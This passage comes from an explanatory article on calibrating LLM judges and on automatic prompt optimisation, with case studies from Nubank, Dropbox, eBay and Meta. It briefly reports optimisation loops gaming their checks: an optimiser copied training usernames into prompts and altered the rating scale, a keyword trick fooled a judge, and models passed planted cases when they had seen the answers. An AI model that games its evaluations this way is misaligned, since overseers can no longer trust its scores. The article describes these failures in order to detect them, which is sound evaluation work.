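Rewording didn't help, but the judge's match rate rose from 46.3% to 51.9% when the rationale came before the score. An improvement is plausible, since a rationale written after the score can't influence it. But the rise is only three repositories. Even if the judge lost none of its earlier matches, three gains would give a p-value of 0.25 in a simple sign test.

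Wahi emphasises a larger gain of 9.3 points, measured from round 5. That comparison isolates the change of order, but round 5 was the worst round. The gain amounts to five repositories, for which the p-value would be at least 0.06. The lower average error also suggests improvement, but each round was run only once. The official HealthBench grader, which also asks for an explanation first, agreed with physicians less well than a simpler format did.

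The reference scores were a problem too, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 repositories. Wahi tuned a model to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average, then used it to score the other 39. Most of the table therefore measures how well one model agrees with another.

This also complicates Wahi's evidence that the judge's prompt had overfitted. With that prompt, the judge matched 80% of the scores on the 15 repositories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on all 54. If those 15 were the ones the engineers scored, as seems likely, the judge matched 12 of their scores and 16 of the other 39 (41%). The gap could be due to overfitting or to the switch from human scores to a model's.

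### Judges that improved with new wording

Other companies have had more success rewriting a judge's prompt. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers. Three analysts labelled conversations with a support agent that helps customers find undelivered bank cards, and explained each label. The majority label counted as correct. GEPA used 70% of the conversations to revise the judges' prompts, and the researchers tested the revised prompts on the other 30%.

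The table gives the judges' accuracy, averaged over five runs. The second column shows the score for always giving the more common answer.

| What the judge checks | Most common answer | Short handwritten prompt | GEPA's prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in reissuing a card | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Verification of customer input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Checks of delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
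| Concise responses | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The gain on delivery data is the most convincing, because it comes from about 245 test conversations. The test for verifying customer input had only about 27, and the optimised judge got about three more of them right than it would have by always giving the same answer.

Nubank's results contradict Wahi's less directly than they may seem to. GEPA had analysts' reasons as well as their labels, made about 500 attempts, and started from brief prompts that left plenty to add. Wahi tried four changes to an existing rubric, and their failure doesn't show that rewording a rubric can't work.

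*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) also reports that prompt revisions raised Cohen's kappa between a judge and human reviewers from 0.37 to 0.55. The developers then froze the judge and used it to improve other prompts. Freezing it keeps later scores comparable, but any remaining mistakes in its judgments go uncorrected and can affect those prompts.

Dropbox used GEPA on a judge that rates how relevant a document is to a search (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026, *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*). The judge's error fell from 8.83 to 4.86, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement with human ratings and 100 is the worst possible. Dropbox counts an unreadable reply as completely wrong, the opposite of the default score in Wahi's prototype. This rewards the optimiser for fixing the format. With a smaller model, the share of unreadable replies fell from 42% to 1%.

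Dropbox's optimiser also copied usernames and phrases from the training examples into the prompt, which raised scores on those examples but didn't help with others. Some of its prompts changed the rating scale from 1–5 to 1–3 or 1–4. The developers added rules against both. For the judge that other Dropbox systems already relied on, they let the optimiser choose only from a list of short instructions based on people's explanations of past errors.

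### What held-out sets and unpassable cases detect

Wahi's loop uses a held-out set to detect prompts that memorise the training cases. It divides the cases once, keeps the same proportion of passes and failures in each part, and never shows the models a held-out case. After each round, the orchestrator reads only the overall held-out pass rate. If the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't, it records a warning.

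On the 100-case suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The similar gains are encouraging, although the held-out gain amounts to only two cases. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so they could show only a large drop. Suites with fewer than 20 cases had no held-out set.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes the same safeguard in a related loop. Claude, Anthropic's model, rewrote tools that let models use services such as Slack, including the descriptions that tell a model how to use each tool. On held-out tasks, the rewritten tools did better than versions written by Anthropic's researchers.

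A held-out set can't reveal the keyword trick, because the same judge scores both parts of the data. It also can't reveal a metric that is too strict. One of Wahi's programs compared the passage a model quoted with a reference passage, and required at least half of the distinct words in the two to appear in both. It rejected correct quotations that left out standard phrases. Anthropic warns developers about graders that reject correct answers over wording or format.

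An *unpassable case* has a reference answer that no honest attempt could produce, so a pass suggests that the answers have leaked or that the scoring is broken. Wahi discovered the idea by accident. A badly written case required the target model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious contract violation, and it passed only in runs where the models had access to the answers. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score before accepting it.

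The retailer could add a complaint that mentions only a late parcel, with a reference answer that wrongly says the customer wants a replacement lamp. A judge that compares summaries with reference answers should fail every accurate summary of that complaint. A pass would mean that the target model had seen the reference answer or that the judge was passing everything. The retailer should keep this case out of the optimiser's feedback, because the optimiser might otherwise try to pass it by adding instructions to invent requests.

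Unpassable cases wouldn't have revealed the keyword trick or the deleted tax rules, because neither depended on access to the answers. A model that copied only some of the answers could also fail the planted case and so go undetected.

### A loop that rewrites a live prompt

The closest published counterpart to Wahi's loops is another project at Dropbox. *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses* (Jumani and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how the company improved the prompt of an assistant that answers questions about users' documents and messages. Dropbox staff first rated a sample of internal chats on five qualities, gave reasons, and marked the type of each failure. An optimiser revised the model judges' prompts to bring their scores closer to those ratings. The judges then scored new versions of the assistant's prompt on past chats, and GEPA used their scores and reasons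 to write the next version.

Dropbox and Wahi both limited most edits to small changes and used automatic checks on the prompt's structure and size, but only Dropbox calibrated its judges against people before using them to change the assistant. Wahi treats the judge as unreliable and builds checks around it, while Dropbox puts more effort into making the judge reliable, and a company could do both.

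After the new prompt launched, incomplete answers fell by 26% and answers that missed a key part of the request fell by 13%. Answers also became 9.8% shorter, so the improvement didn't come simply from the assistant writing more. Jumani and Meyerzon don't say whether people or the judges counted the incomplete answers. If the judges did, the 26% measures improvement in the same kind of score that the loop was optimising. They also don't give the original rate, so the fall could be from 50% to 37% or from 10% to 7.4%.

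### Results from outside the loop

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) warns that acting automatically on a weak judge's feedback can leave a system worse than no intervention would. It advises developers to check repairs with a measure from outside the feedback loop. A company with many customers can use customer outcomes as that measure.

Nubank compared versions of its card-delivery agent in live trials. Customers rated the service after each conversation, and the score was the percentage who would recommend it minus the percentage who were unhappy with it. The new agent scored 37 points higher than the older system. Versions that the judges rated higher also tended to get higher customer scores, which is good evidence that the judges measured something useful.

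The 37 points don't measure automatic prompt optimisation, because people wrote the agent's prompts and later versions also had new tools, such as one for ordering a replacement card. The evidence linking the two kinds of score is also incomplete. Nubank used the judges to screen out weak versions, so it couldn't learn whether customers would have liked the ones it rejected.

In a follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested new versions on simulated customers and allowed only those that met a criterion set in advance into a live trial. An openly available model chosen this way raised the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

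In *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation*, Sundar and Morabia (2026) compared ways of improving the prompts used to write evidence documents for disputes between buyers and sellers at eBay. Each version covered the same 600 disputes, and the outside measure was whether a dispute ended in a win.

| Feedback used to revise the prompt | Disputes won | Average quality rating (out of 5) |
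| --- | --- | --- |
| None (fixed prompt) | 34.7% | 3.18 |
| Automated judge | 41.3% | 3.82 |
| Human reviewers | 42.2% | 3.97 |
| Both | 45.7% | 4.40 |

Using feedback from both people and the judge won 4.3 points more disputes than using the judge alone (p = 0.002) and 3.5 points more than using people alone (p = 0.026). Sundar and Morabia describe the comparison as matched rather than randomised. A real dispute normally has one outcome, and they don't explain how they obtained a separate result for every version of the document. Until they do, the figures are weak evidence that people add something a judge misses, although they appear to be the best evidence from production.

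### Judges that stop matching people

A judge can also run for a long time before anyone discovers that it doesn't work. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a panel of judges at Meta that assessed conversations between customers and business chatbots. They measured its *net detection rate*:

net detection rate = share of real failures flagged − share of sound conversations flagged

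A judge that flags 70% of the failures and 20% of the sound conversations has a rate of 0.5. A judge that flags 40% of each has a rate of 0, because its verdict says nothing about which conversations failed. If the judge's error rates stay the same,

expected change in the measured failure rate = net detection rate × true change

With a rate of 0.5, a prompt that cuts failures by 10 points will appear to cut them by 5. With a rate of 0, the improvement will not show up in the scores, and an optimisation loop would choose among prompts by chance.

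Meta's panel had been in use for more than a year when auditors first compared it with independently reviewed human labels. Its net detection rate for failures caused by the chatbot was −0.022, no better than chance. The measures for its individual parts had all looked acceptable, and human reviewers working alongside it had been making up for its errors. Over later audits, the rate rose to 0.22, 0.33 and then 0.55. Meta changed its guidelines, judges and reviewer training during that time, so the figures don't show which change helped.

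Even a good judge can lose accuracy when the cases it grades change. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this *judge drift* and tested repeated prompt optimisation as a remedy. They replayed labelled shopping conversations 500 exchanges at a time and revised the judge's prompt at up to six points. The revisions could restore agreement with people after a deliberate shift in the data, but no method or schedule always worked best.

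That test supplied a human rating for every exchange as soon as the judge had scored it. A working company would have far fewer ratings, and they would arrive later. If the retailer began selling furniture, its judge might have to score complaints about missing screws and failed deliveries, which the clerks had never graded. The retailer would need new ratings from the clerks to find out whether the old rubric still worked.
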